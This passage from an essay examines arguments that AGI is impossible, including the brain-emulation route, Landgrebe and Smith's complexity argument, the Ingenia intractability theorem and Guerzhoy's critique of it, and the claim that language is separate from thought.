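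Rapaport (2023) recalls in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin used aircraft to make the same point about AI in 1977: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." That is true of feathers, but the Wright brothers understood a good deal about flight. In 1901 they tested scores of small wings in a home-made wind tunnel because they no longer trusted the published figures for lift. They also got the idea of steering by twisting the wings from watching birds. They needed to understand what flight requires, but not most of how birds achieve it.

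The history of porcelain best supports the premise. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij describe in *Modern Alchemy* how long Europeans took to reproduce it. Chinese potters had perfected porcelain by the fourteenth century, and small amounts were already reaching Europe. Entrepreneurs tried to imitate it with glass, soapstone and animal bones, and governments sent spies. A workshop in Florence made a softer imitation in about 1575, but Europeans didn't produce true porcelain until 1708, when the alchemist Johann Böttger made it in Saxony.

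The search took so long because there were so many recipes to try. Fifty possible ingredients can be combined in 2<sup>50</sup> ways, or about a million billion, before anyone chooses the quantities or the heat of the kiln. (Guest and colleagues give a much larger number, which seems to be a mistake.) They believe the search needed stolen knowledge. The dates they give make this doubtful for the best-known leak, two letters in which a Jesuit missionary described the Chinese method. He wrote the first in 1712, four years after Böttger had succeeded.

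The Chinese potters and Böttger made porcelain without a modern chemical theory of it. Like the maize farmers, they succeeded because they could make many attempts and tell good results from bad ones. So people can match something without a theory of how it works, and the second premise is false as a general rule. The weaker claim that working without a theory can take centuries is still true.

### Search by computer and the bitter lesson

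Computers can make attempts far faster than potters can. Developers understand the procedure that trains a language model, because they designed it, but they can't fully explain the abilities that result. Rapaport describes most current AI systems as black boxes.

Nobody had to work out how the brain translates a letter or writes a computer program before training a network that does both. So the premise that building an ability requires understanding it is wrong for those abilities, at least. It might still be true of general intelligence as a whole, but anyone who thinks so has to explain why a method that has worked for so many abilities must fail for the rest.

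Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that understanding human thought can even hinder AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he writes that researchers in several fields built their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which helped at first, but progress then levelled off. Eventually a general method that used much more computation overtook them. Most researchers in computer chess had relied on human understanding of the game and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

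Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. If the amount a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty. A method based on search or learning can use all of the increase, whereas a list of rules about chess gets no better. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries people have already made.

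Human knowledge has contributed more than this suggests. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, also used opening moves and ways of judging positions that its engineers had prepared with grandmasters. Image networks rely on convolution, which means looking for the same small pattern everywhere in a picture. Sutton mentions convolution as one of the few ideas that modern systems still build in, but it came partly from studies of the visual cortex in cats. Reinforcement learning draws heavily on psychologists' work on how animals learn. Even a little knowledge of brains and behaviour has therefore helped a great deal when it was about how to learn or perceive rather than what to think.

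In a 2025 interview, IBM's *Der Mann, der der KI das Lernen beigebracht hat*, Sutton said that more computation helps but isn't the core of intelligence. That September, in *Richard Sutton*, Patel asked him whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. Sutton replied that they use massive computation but also a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel suggested starting with a language model and then letting it learn from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it.

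Mathematics is so far an exception to that pattern. In June 2026 Sutton said that generative AI is not capable of real discovery, according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*. That general claim was wrong, since language models proved several famous conjectures that autumn. But he had told Patel that mathematics is a different kind of task, closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

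Even Sutton thinks engineers need a theory of learning, though they can do without a theory of what people know. He told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. In a July 2026 talk, which 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, he urged researchers to look for the basic principles of intelligence and ignore the particular contents of human minds. He thought AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. His new company, Oak Lab, is trying to build an agent with a trillion parameters that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

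### Copying a brain without a theory of thought

Brain emulation is the most literal way to replicate human intelligence. Its supporters hope to copy a brain in enough detail that the copy thinks, whether or not anyone can explain how. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original. An emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on a person's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention. The model will probably make something up. An emulation of the person's brain would either find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

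The work has three stages. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain, and stimulate some of them to see how others respond. They preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices and trace every neuron through them. They also need to identify molecules, such as the receptors at each synapse, which ordinary electron microscopes mostly can't show. Finally, they build a computer model from the wiring, adjust it to fit the recordings, and test it in a simulated body and on activity that wasn't used to adjust it.

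Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing each neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm connectome and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a way to map a whole mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, in about five years for $100 million. The method would swell the tissue to twenty times its size, give each neuron coloured labels and use AI to check the tracing. At the same price per neuron, about $1.43, a human brain would cost $123 billion, but the price would probably be higher because human neurons are larger and have more connections.

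Recording neural activity is further behind, and no method has captured every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this gap to last, so researchers will have to use the structure and molecules of most neurons in a large brain to infer how they behave. Nobody can yet do this reliably. Memory and data transfer between processors have replaced calculation speed as the main hardware problem in simulating mammal brains.

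The most advanced whole-brain models are of flies. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual body that showed several behaviours. The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the brain model was based on a 2024 paper, and that Eon hadn't released the new part, the connection to the body. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years. According to Asimov Press' essay, the first human brain will probably run on a computer within the next few decades, which would be too late for anyone hoping to reach AGI soon through emulation.

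Even copying a brain requires some understanding of it, because researchers can't include every molecule and have to decide what to leave out. A monk can copy a Greek manuscript without reading Greek, but he has to know that the shapes of the letters matter and the stains on the page don't. If he mistakes the accents for stains, he will spoil the text. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, glial cells (which support neurons), the rules by which synapses change and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the things that might matter in a brain, and say that nobody knows how much each one does.

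They want to find out by experiment which details a model needs, using wiring, activity and molecular data collected from the same individual worms, fish and flies. This would provide an understanding of the parts. Researchers could simulate the processor in an old games console because they knew what a transistor does, even though standard neuroscience methods failed to reveal how the processor worked as a whole. Similarly, a successful emulation would require a good theory of neurons, but no theory of how people reason. The copy might be nearly as hard to explain as the original, though it would be much easier to experiment on.

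### Whether reverse engineering works on minds

Many cognitive scientists describe their work as reverse engineering the mind. Guest and colleagues argue that this phrase combines two methods with incompatible rules. Porcelain is their example of reverse engineering a substance. A copy succeeds if its material properties match the original's, so each additional matching property, such as whiteness or translucency, makes it more likely that the copy is real porcelain.

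Their computer example is the mainframes that the Soviet Union and its allies built to run software for IBM's System/360. IBM's machines reached the market in 1965, and the first clone appeared in 1971. The clones had to run the same programs and give the same outputs, but could be quite different inside. One clone had several speed-enhancing features that no single IBM model combined. Physical similarity is poor evidence that two computers are behaving alike. Two identical laptops can show different things on their screens, and a laptop can play the same film as a tiny single-board computer.

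According to Guest and colleagues, scientists who believe that the mind is a computer often test their models in a way that conflicts with that belief. These scientists compare a neural network's activity with brain recordings and treat a high correlation as a sign that the network works like the brain. But if thinking is computation, very different mechanisms can carry it out, so the correlation may mean little.

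They also think that neither method could work on a mind, because nobody engineered one. The engineers who cloned IBM's computers had manuals and a full list of the machines' instructions, and they knew that a designer had divided the machines into modules. The brain has no manual and no designer whose intentions could explain its layout. Without such help, even checking whether a copy matches the original is hard. Computer scientists have proved that no procedure can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same outputs.

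The warning about correlations is useful but too strong. Suppose two sealed computers sort lists of names. When the list doubles in length, one takes four times as long and the other takes only slightly more than twice as long. They give identical outputs, but the timings make it very likely that they use different methods. Psychologists use people's reaction times and errors in much the same way. Such data can rule out many wrong theories, though they can't identify a single right one.

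The theorem about programs doesn't rule out matching either. It rules out a single procedure that works for every pair of programs, but people may still be able to check a particular pair. And AGI doesn't have to give the same output as some person in every situation, since no two people do that. Guest and colleagues have a good case against treating a model as a copy of the mind just because it resembles the brain in some respects, but that leaves open whether a machine can match what minds do.

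In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) criticize a broader view they call "makeism". They divide it into three claims: that people can build cognition in a computer, that building it is enough to be able to explain it, and that nobody can explain it without building it. The philosopher Fred Dretske defended something like the third claim in his paper "If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works".

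Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the mind may be a computer, but they reject makeism. They think the idea of computation is most useful for testing theories, for instance by proving with pencil and paper that a theory requires more computation than any brain could perform. In their view, an AI system that seems human is a "decoy" that distracts researchers from explaining real minds.

This counts against the argument from lack of understanding. The argument's second premise is that people can't build a mind they can't explain, which is equivalent to saying that anyone who builds a mind can explain it. Anyone who denies that building brings understanding must therefore reject the premise. Language models are a good reason to reject it, since their developers built systems with many human abilities and still can't fully explain them. Van Rooij and colleagues don't need the premise, because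 their case against AGI is a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable.

### Whether the brain is too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that we will never understand human intelligence well enough to build it. As Rapaport summarizes their argument, the human brain is a complex system, and mathematics can't model complex systems well enough to predict what they will do. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which would require such a model, so they conclude that AGI is impossible.

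They give two main reasons why mathematics cannot adequately model complex systems. What a system does next can depend on the distant past, just as a remark may make sense only because of something a friend said an hour ago. Averages over many cases or long periods also lose information that matters in a particular case. As a result, they say, the errors of any approximate model grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a million doubles every minute, it will be as large as the quantity being predicted after 20 minutes.

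Rapaport's main reply is that AGI requires functional equivalence, meaning a system that does what human intelligence does by whatever method, rather than a recreated brain. He also asks whose brain the engineers would have to emulate. People's abilities vary, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

A good weather model can keep producing realistic weather for years, with showers and cold spells in the right seasons, even though small errors grow too fast for any model to predict whether it will rain in Leeds at noon two months from now. A conversational machine's task is similar, because it has to give a sensible reply rather than predict what one particular person would say next.

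Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a machine also has to act in a world full of complex systems, where inexact predictions aren't good enough. Rapaport points out that people manage with inexact predictions too. People accept that drivers sometimes have accidents, so a self-driving car needs to be at least as safe as a human driver, but doesn't need a mathematical proof of safety. He adds that any useful model has to leave things out. For example, a balloonist couldn't fly if he had to track every atom of gas.

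He also distinguishes between not knowing how to model the brain fully and its being impossible. Landgrebe and Smith may have shown that nobody currently knows how, but they conclude that nobody ever could. To establish that, they would need a proof like Turing's that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Instead, they rely on the judgement of eminent physicists that the necessary revolution in mathematics won't happen. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but such a machine would violate known physical laws, and a brain doesn't.

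Progress in language models has weakened one of their more specific claims, that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. By 2025 language models could pass as people in five-minute chats, and they now work through long technical discussions. This falls short of handling any conversation, but it is far more than the argument allowed for. Still, Rapaport shows only that AGI hasn't been proven impossible, not how to build it.

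### Whether one could tell without a theory

A more modest claim is that people might build a general intelligence without understanding it, but couldn't know that they had succeeded. This is very plausible if they build it by copying a brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and his colleagues connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. Worms have no legs, so they trained a neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, but it revealed nothing about either animal. Someone who judged it by its walk might have thought it had a copy of a fly's nervous system. To know whether an emulation is faithful, researchers have to look inside it, for example by checking that activating one neuron has the same effects as in the animal.

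Matching human intelligence requires less understanding than replicating it. European buyers could recognise porcelain without knowing any chemistry, because they knew what they wanted from it. An employer can judge whether a machine does a job well without a theory of the human mind, as long as they can say what doing it well means. Researchers still disagree about what general intelligence includes, and a theory of the brain wouldn't settle the disagreement.

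The difficulty comes with tasks that nobody has tested. Suppose a machine completes 300 tasks, drawn at random from a particular job, without a single failure. If it really failed 1% of the time, the chance of such a run would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05,$$

so the employer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%. No theory of intelligence comes into this calculation. But it applies only to tasks like those in the sample. If the job changes, or the machine moves to another one, the 300 successes may say little.

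Engineers can often use a theory to avoid testing every case. If a bridge holds 100 tonnes, they can normally infer that it will hold 90 in the same position, because they understand how loads affect it. Experience allows some similar inferences about people, since someone who can do one task can usually do closely related ones. It is a poorer guide to machines, as Claude's unreadable write-up of the Riemann hypothesis proof illustrates. Without a better theory of how such systems work, developers have to test each new kind of task separately, and nobody can test them all.

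## Whether learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues believe they have proved that nobody can realistically train an AGI, by which they mean a system with human-like or human-level cognition in every domain. Such a system could play chess, work out why its opponent was angry, and write a novel. They grant that thinking may be a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they claim that finding it from examples of human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

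The Ingenia theorem is named after an imaginary engineer. Most arguments against AGI start from the faults of existing systems, but the theorem would apply to every future method of machine learning too.

### Hard problems and proof by reduction

Computer scientists judge how hard a problem is by how quickly the time needed to solve it grows with its size, *n*. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. On a computer that does a billion steps a second, a method with *n*³ steps solves a problem of size 100 in a thousandth of a second, while one with 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps takes about 40 trillion years. Theorists call a problem tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it.

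The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding them takes much longer. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of sudoku, where checking a finished grid is easy but filling one in can take a lot of trial and error. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. This open question is whether P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, equals NP.

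Theorists usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by a reduction, which means showing that anyone who could solve it quickly could also quickly solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. For example, it is NP-hard to colour the dots of a network with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. A reduction from this problem shows that it is also NP-hard to fit a university's exams into three sessions so that no student has two at once. If each dot becomes an exam, and each line becomes a student who takes both of the exams it joins, then any timetable without clashes gives a valid colouring, with one colour for each session. Anyone who could quickly timetable every university's exams could therefore quickly colour every network, so timetabling must be NP-hard too.

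The reduction relies on a program that can solve every timetabling problem, because the students in it are imaginary and take whatever odd combinations of subjects the network requires. A program that could timetable only real universities, where most students choose from a few standard combinations, might be no use for colouring networks.

### Dr Ingenia's task

Dr Ingenia, the imaginary engineer, wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Van Rooij and colleagues give her much better conditions than any real engineer has. She can keep drawing examples free of errors and bias, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists.

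In the formal version, each situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, at most *K* bits long, for which

$$\Pr_{s}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n).$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing. The small margin *ε* must be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/*n<sup>d</sup>* for some fixed *d* once *n* is large enough.

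Suppose people might show any of 4 out of 16 possible behaviours, *n* is 100 and *d* is 2. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, so Ingenia's program has to succeed at least 25.01% of the time. Her method also needs only a non-negligible chance of producing such a program. Van Rooij and colleagues made these requirements weak on purpose. They reason that if even this task is intractable, building a machine that behaves like a person most of the time must be at least as hard.

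### How the proof works

The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a supply of examples, each pairing a string of *n* bits with a single bit, and a size limit of *k* bits. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a promise that one of them does. In the perfect case, some fast program within the size limit always predicts the single bit correctly. In the chance case, no program within the limit does noticeably better than a coin toss, however long it runs.

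Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard to tell whether some short program predicts the data perfectly or every short program does little better than coin-tossing. To make each example, he picks a random secret bit and splits it into shares, so that only certain groups of shares can recover it. He then encrypts each share with its own long random key and puts all the encrypted shares into the example's string. A program that contains the keys to one sufficient group can recover the secret every time, and the program is short if the group is small. Deciding whether a short program exists therefore means deciding whether a small sufficient group exists, which theorists already knew to be NP-hard.

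Now suppose Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations, the single bits as behaviours, and *k* as the size limit *K*.
2. Run Ingenia's method on the examples to get a program.
3. Test the program on fresh examples.
4. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program is clearly right more than half the time, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

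Suppose that in the perfect case one run in ten produces a program that is right 51% of the time. The probability that 100 runs produce no such program is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000. In the chance case, each program would score very close to 50% on a million fresh examples, and even the best of 100 would almost never reach 50.5%. The procedure therefore nearly always gives the right answer, and it is fast if Ingenia's method is. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist.

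Like most results of this kind, the conclusion depends on an unproved assumption. Hirahara's reduction and the procedure above both use random choices, so the proof must assume slightly more than that P and NP differ. It must assume that no fast method, even one that uses random choices and occasionally makes a mistake, can solve every problem in NP. Most theorists believe this too, so the assumption is not the weak point of the argument.

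### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues draw sweeping conclusions from the theorem. They argue that no existing AI system can be the solution to an intractable problem, because engineers built each one in a limited time. They infer that all these systems go wrong in exponentially many situations and are at best "decoys", which seem human until someone tests them properly. They say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

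They also apply the result to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because each has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They don't think engineers could get round it by building the capacities separately, because anyone who could quickly build the parts and quickly combine them would have a fast way of building the whole.

Existing language models appear to meet Ingenia's standard, which is only to do slightly better than guessing, although van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet it. When a language model continues a 1,000-word passage, it chooses from tens of thousands of possible tokens and usually picks one that a person might have written. Random guessing would produce gibberish. Such a passage takes up about 48,000 bits when stored in the usual way, so this success isn't limited to a trivially small *n*.

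Strictly speaking, no such success can refute the theorem, because it is about how difficulty grows as *n* increases without limit. For the same reason, the theorem can't show that a system fails at any particular size. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) raises a similar objection to using complexity theory in psychology, on the grounds that human intelligence is finite.

### Human data and arbitrary data

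Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found a more basic error. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol for two different sources of data. When they introduce Ingenia's task, her examples come from human behaviour. In the proof, her method must learn from whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and those can follow any pattern a computer can generate quickly. Guerzhoy quotes their appendix, which requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution".

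A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still fail on Hirahara's encrypted secrets. The second step of the procedure would then fail without producing a contradiction. Concluding that human behaviour is intractable to learn because the general problem is intractable is the same mistake as concluding that nobody can timetable a real university because nobody can timetable every invented one.

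Van Rooij and colleagues did prove that some patterns are easy to compute but can't be learned quickly from examples. Computer scientists have known this, under slightly different assumptions, since Leslie Valiant founded the mathematical theory of learning in 1984. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) gives his reason. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no fast method can tell from random ones. A fast learner that could predict these outputs could also tell them from random ones, so no such learner can exist if the cryptography is sound.

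Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would apply to tasks machines can already learn, because nothing in its mathematics is specific to people. One could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and "prove" that no machine can learn to label them, although neural networks learned to do that in 2012. One could also "prove" that no machine can learn to sort pictures into dark and light, with the boundary at an average brightness of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A simple program can learn that rule, so the argument must contain an error.

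This objection is decisive. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem, has since accepted Guerzhoy's paper.

### Worst cases and actual cases

If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. Many cases may still be easy. The travelling salesperson problem, for example, is easy when all the cities lie on a circle. *Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of jigsaws, which are easy if the pieces have an obvious pattern and may require a painstaking search if they don't.

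Guerzhoy's example is satisfiability, or SAT. A host has a list of conditions for a party, such as "Ann, Bob or Carla must come", and wants to know whether any guest list meets them all. The problem is NP-hard if the conditions can have three alternatives each, but a computer can solve it quickly if none has more than two, a case called 2-SAT. If one condition is "Dev comes or Ann stays away" and the host leaves Dev out, Ann has to stay away, which may settle whether someone else comes, and so on until the chain ends or leads to a contradiction. With three alternatives, ruling one out still leaves a choice between the other two, and the choices multiply.

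It would be wrong to tell this host that the party is hopeless because SAT is NP-hard, since all the conditions might have only two alternatives, which would make the problem tractable. Van Rooij and colleagues would similarly need to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases of learning. It isn't arbitrary. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the scenes they respond to have a regular visual structure. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour intractable to learn, not that this structure makes it tractable.

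Hirahara's hard cases are particularly unlike anything an AI developer faces. He notes that Gaussian elimination, a standard way of solving simultaneous equations, easily finds a perfect rule for them. For strings of 1,000 bits, this takes roughly 1,000 suitable examples and a billion steps. The hard part is finding out whether any such rule fits within the size limit. Ingenia could therefore learn these examples easily if she had enough extra memory, which van Rooij and colleagues allow. More memory would not help her learn pseudorandom functions, but the argument would then depend on assumptions about cryptography, and theorists have found serious obstacles to proving NP-hardness without a size limit.

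Mathematics shows that the cases people care about can be easier than the worst case. Finding a proof of a given length in a formal language is NP-hard in general, and Quanta Magazine lists automated theorem-proving among the things that would become easy if P equalled NP. Yet language models proved the local smoothing conjecture and, with an expert's guidance, the Riemann hypothesis. Finding these proofs didn't require a method that finds every proof. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the long-running blog Computational Complexity, goes further and says that AI and other advances already provide most of the good practical consequences of P = NP.

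### The role of inductive bias

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learning method can't do well on everything, but it can still do well on structured data. To do so, it needs an inductive bias that suits the structure. Convolution, for example, suits photographs but would not help with Hirahara's encrypted strings.

It matters whether the data are human or arbitrary, as an extreme case shows. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program behaves as people do. A "learning method" could ignore all its examples and simply print that program. It would be fast and would always succeed on human behaviour. Ingenia can't use this method, because she doesn't know the program, but its existence means that a theorem allowing her any conceivable method can't rule out success on one fixed pattern. NP-hardness doesn't settle the practical question of whether engineers can find a bias that makes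 learning feasible without already knowing the answer.

Children seem to have such a bias. Within a few years they come to behave much like other people, after seeing far fewer examples than a language model gets. They start with brains shaped by evolution, and engineers may never find anything as good. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find a suitable bias for AGI, but he knows of no proof that finding one is impossible.

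### Attempts to save the theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they made Ingenia's conditions so favourable. Guerzhoy replies that they also made her task harder by requiring her to learn from any data at all. If so, the real task could be easier than hers, and the result doesn't establish a lower bound.

The intractability argument limits the data to patterns that a computer can generate quickly, which is reasonable if the mind is an efficient computer. But these patterns still include encrypted messages and strings of nonsense that no person would produce.

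A more promising way to repair the theorem would be to find the hard cases within human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, including ones for encryption, so some of what they do might be impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every algorithm, because their working memory is limited and they often need pen and paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down along the way, and the task may become unnatural if the data omit those steps. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad (a random key used only once). But other people can't predict them either, so a machine's failure to do so wouldn't count against its intelligence. Supporters of the theorem would have to find behaviour that is unlearnable and also matters.

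Van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), restate the theorem without addressing Guerzhoy's objection. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI. In a footnote to the preprint, they accept that AI systems may predict or mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks" and deny only that the systems can do so across all domains.

The proof has no premise about how many domains a task covers, so if it applies to broad tasks, it also applies to narrow ones such as the ImageNet and brightness tasks. A pattern can also cover an unlimited range of situations without being hard to learn. For example, the rule for adding two numbers covers infinitely many sums, and children learn it at school.

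In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) also questions whether sceptics are entitled to assume that P and NP differ. He argues that physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language, so if producing them is intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. He would sooner doubt the assumption that P and NP differ.

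This argument is weaker against the Ingenia theorem than his original objection. Evolution had no examples of human behaviour to learn from, so its success doesn't show that learning from such examples is tractable.

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that a search can fail even when its target exists. But they ask for a proven method before anyone may call AGI inevitable, while most forecasts claim only that it is likely. Experiments and past progress can support that weaker claim without a theorem.

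### Human-like and human-level

Even a sound proof about human-like behaviour would leave open whether a machine could match human abilities, because Ingenia's program succeeds when it does something a person might do. By this standard, a chess program fails in a situation where it plays a brilliant move no person would consider, and succeeds where it copies a common blunder.

Van Rooij and colleagues mean the theorem to cover human-level systems as well. They could try to extend it by counting competent actions, rather than human ones, as successes. But they would then have to prove that competent behaviour is intractable to learn, and Guerzhoy's objection would apply again, because competent behaviour isn't arbitrary either. Developers also don't have to rely on human examples alone. For instance, reinforcement learning with an automatic checker gives a model information that Ingenia's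 examples don't contain.

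## The argument that language is not thought

The Ingenia theorem, if it were sound, would apply to every kind of machine learning. A more popular argument targets only language models, and it starts from neuroscience. Benjamin Riley, the founder of a venture called Cognitive Resonance, made it in The Verge in November 2025. In premises, the argument of Riley (2025), in *Large language mistake*, is:

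1. Human thinking is largely independent of human language.
2. Language models only model language. They imitate how people communicate, not how people reason.
3. So there is little reason to expect that better models of language will match or surpass human intelligence.

The conclusion is about matching human abilities by any means. Riley is inconsistent about how strong it is. He writes here of having "little reason to believe", but later says that AI will be "forever trapped" in the vocabulary of its training data. Landymore's headline, *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says*, states the stronger version, though the weaker one is easier to defend.

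### People who think without language

Riley takes the first premise from *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024), a review of the evidence. Part of that evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Researchers first locate a person's language network, a set of areas usually in the left hemisphere, by comparing activity while the person reads sentences and while they read lists of made-up words. The person then does arithmetic, reads computer code or thinks about what somebody else believes. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the language areas are largely inactive during such tasks, which use other brain networks instead.

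The rest of the evidence comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Some people with severe aphasia can still do mathematics, plan and find their way around. The New York Times (2024) reports that some can also do algebra and play chess, and describes an experiment in which people with aphasia saw 123 and 321 and worked out that 456 should become 654.

Logic is a harder test, because many philosophers have thought it depends on language. Kean, Fung and colleagues scanned 29 adults for *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (2026). In one task, 17 of them had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7. Their language areas were slightly more active when they were searching for a rule than when they were applying one they knew. This difference was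 about a sixth as large as the difference between reading sentences and reading made-up words. In another task, 23 of them judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. Their language areas were active because they had to read the sentences, but were no more active when the deduction was harder.

Kean and colleagues also tested two men with profound aphasia, S.A. and G.S. Neither could reliably tell who had splashed whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet S.A. found 19 of 25 number rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, scores in line with those of 40 people of similar age without brain damage. On a standard test of shape puzzles, S.A. did better than about 99% of people his age and G.S. better than about 96%.

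Kean and colleagues acknowledge that two people is a very small sample. They explain that such severe aphasia is rare, and that people with milder aphasia might be reasoning with what remains of their language network. The same few patients also appear in more than one study. S.A. took part in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, which found that the language areas respond when healthy people judge pictures of events, even though people can make these judgments without them. Still, one person who reasons well with almost no grammar is enough to refute the claim that adults need grammar to reason.

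Some evidence goes against this argument. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with worse aphasia tend to do worse on complex reasoning tasks. Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke often damages neighbouring areas too, which is plausible and would also explain why some patients' reasoning is unaffected. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* reports that briefly inhibiting part of a classic language area with magnetic pulses made healthy volunteers worse at a linguistic task but not at deduction. Inhibiting an area linked to logic seemed to have the opposite effect, but that result was not statistically significant.

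S.A. and G.S. had also used language for decades before they lost it, so their cases can't show whether people need language to learn to reason. Deaf children whose parents don't know sign language are better evidence, because some grow up for years with almost no language. Fedorenko and colleagues say these children can still learn mathematics and work out causes, although the deprivation harms them and delays some kinds of reasoning. The first premise is therefore well supported for adults and fairly well supported for children. According to The New York Times, Noam Chomsky and others reject the further claim that language is mainly for communication, but Riley's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

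### What a machine can learn from text

The argument becomes doubtful when it moves from brains to machines. A woman who learned chess from books and later lost her language in a stroke might still play well, because her brain no longer needs language to use what she learned through it. Her case would show that chess and language are separate in her brain, but also that text can teach chess. In *The Larger Language Mistake*, the blogger rollofthedice2 argues more generally that two abilities can be separate in the brain without being separate in the information that language carries. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves call language a powerful tool for passing on knowledge.

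Predicting text can also reward reasoning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detective novel, where predicting a word near the end may require deduction, an understanding of motives and some physics. Suppose the next word is the murderer's name and there are five suspects. A model that has learned only how such novels sound might give each suspect a probability of 0.2, for a penalty of −ln 0.2, or 1.61. A model that has worked out the answer and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11. Training therefore favours changes to the network that help it identify the murderer.

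But if only one word in a thousand depends on such reasoning, getting it right lowers the average penalty by just 0.0015, whereas grammar matters in every sentence. This may help explain why early language models wrote fluently long before they reasoned well.

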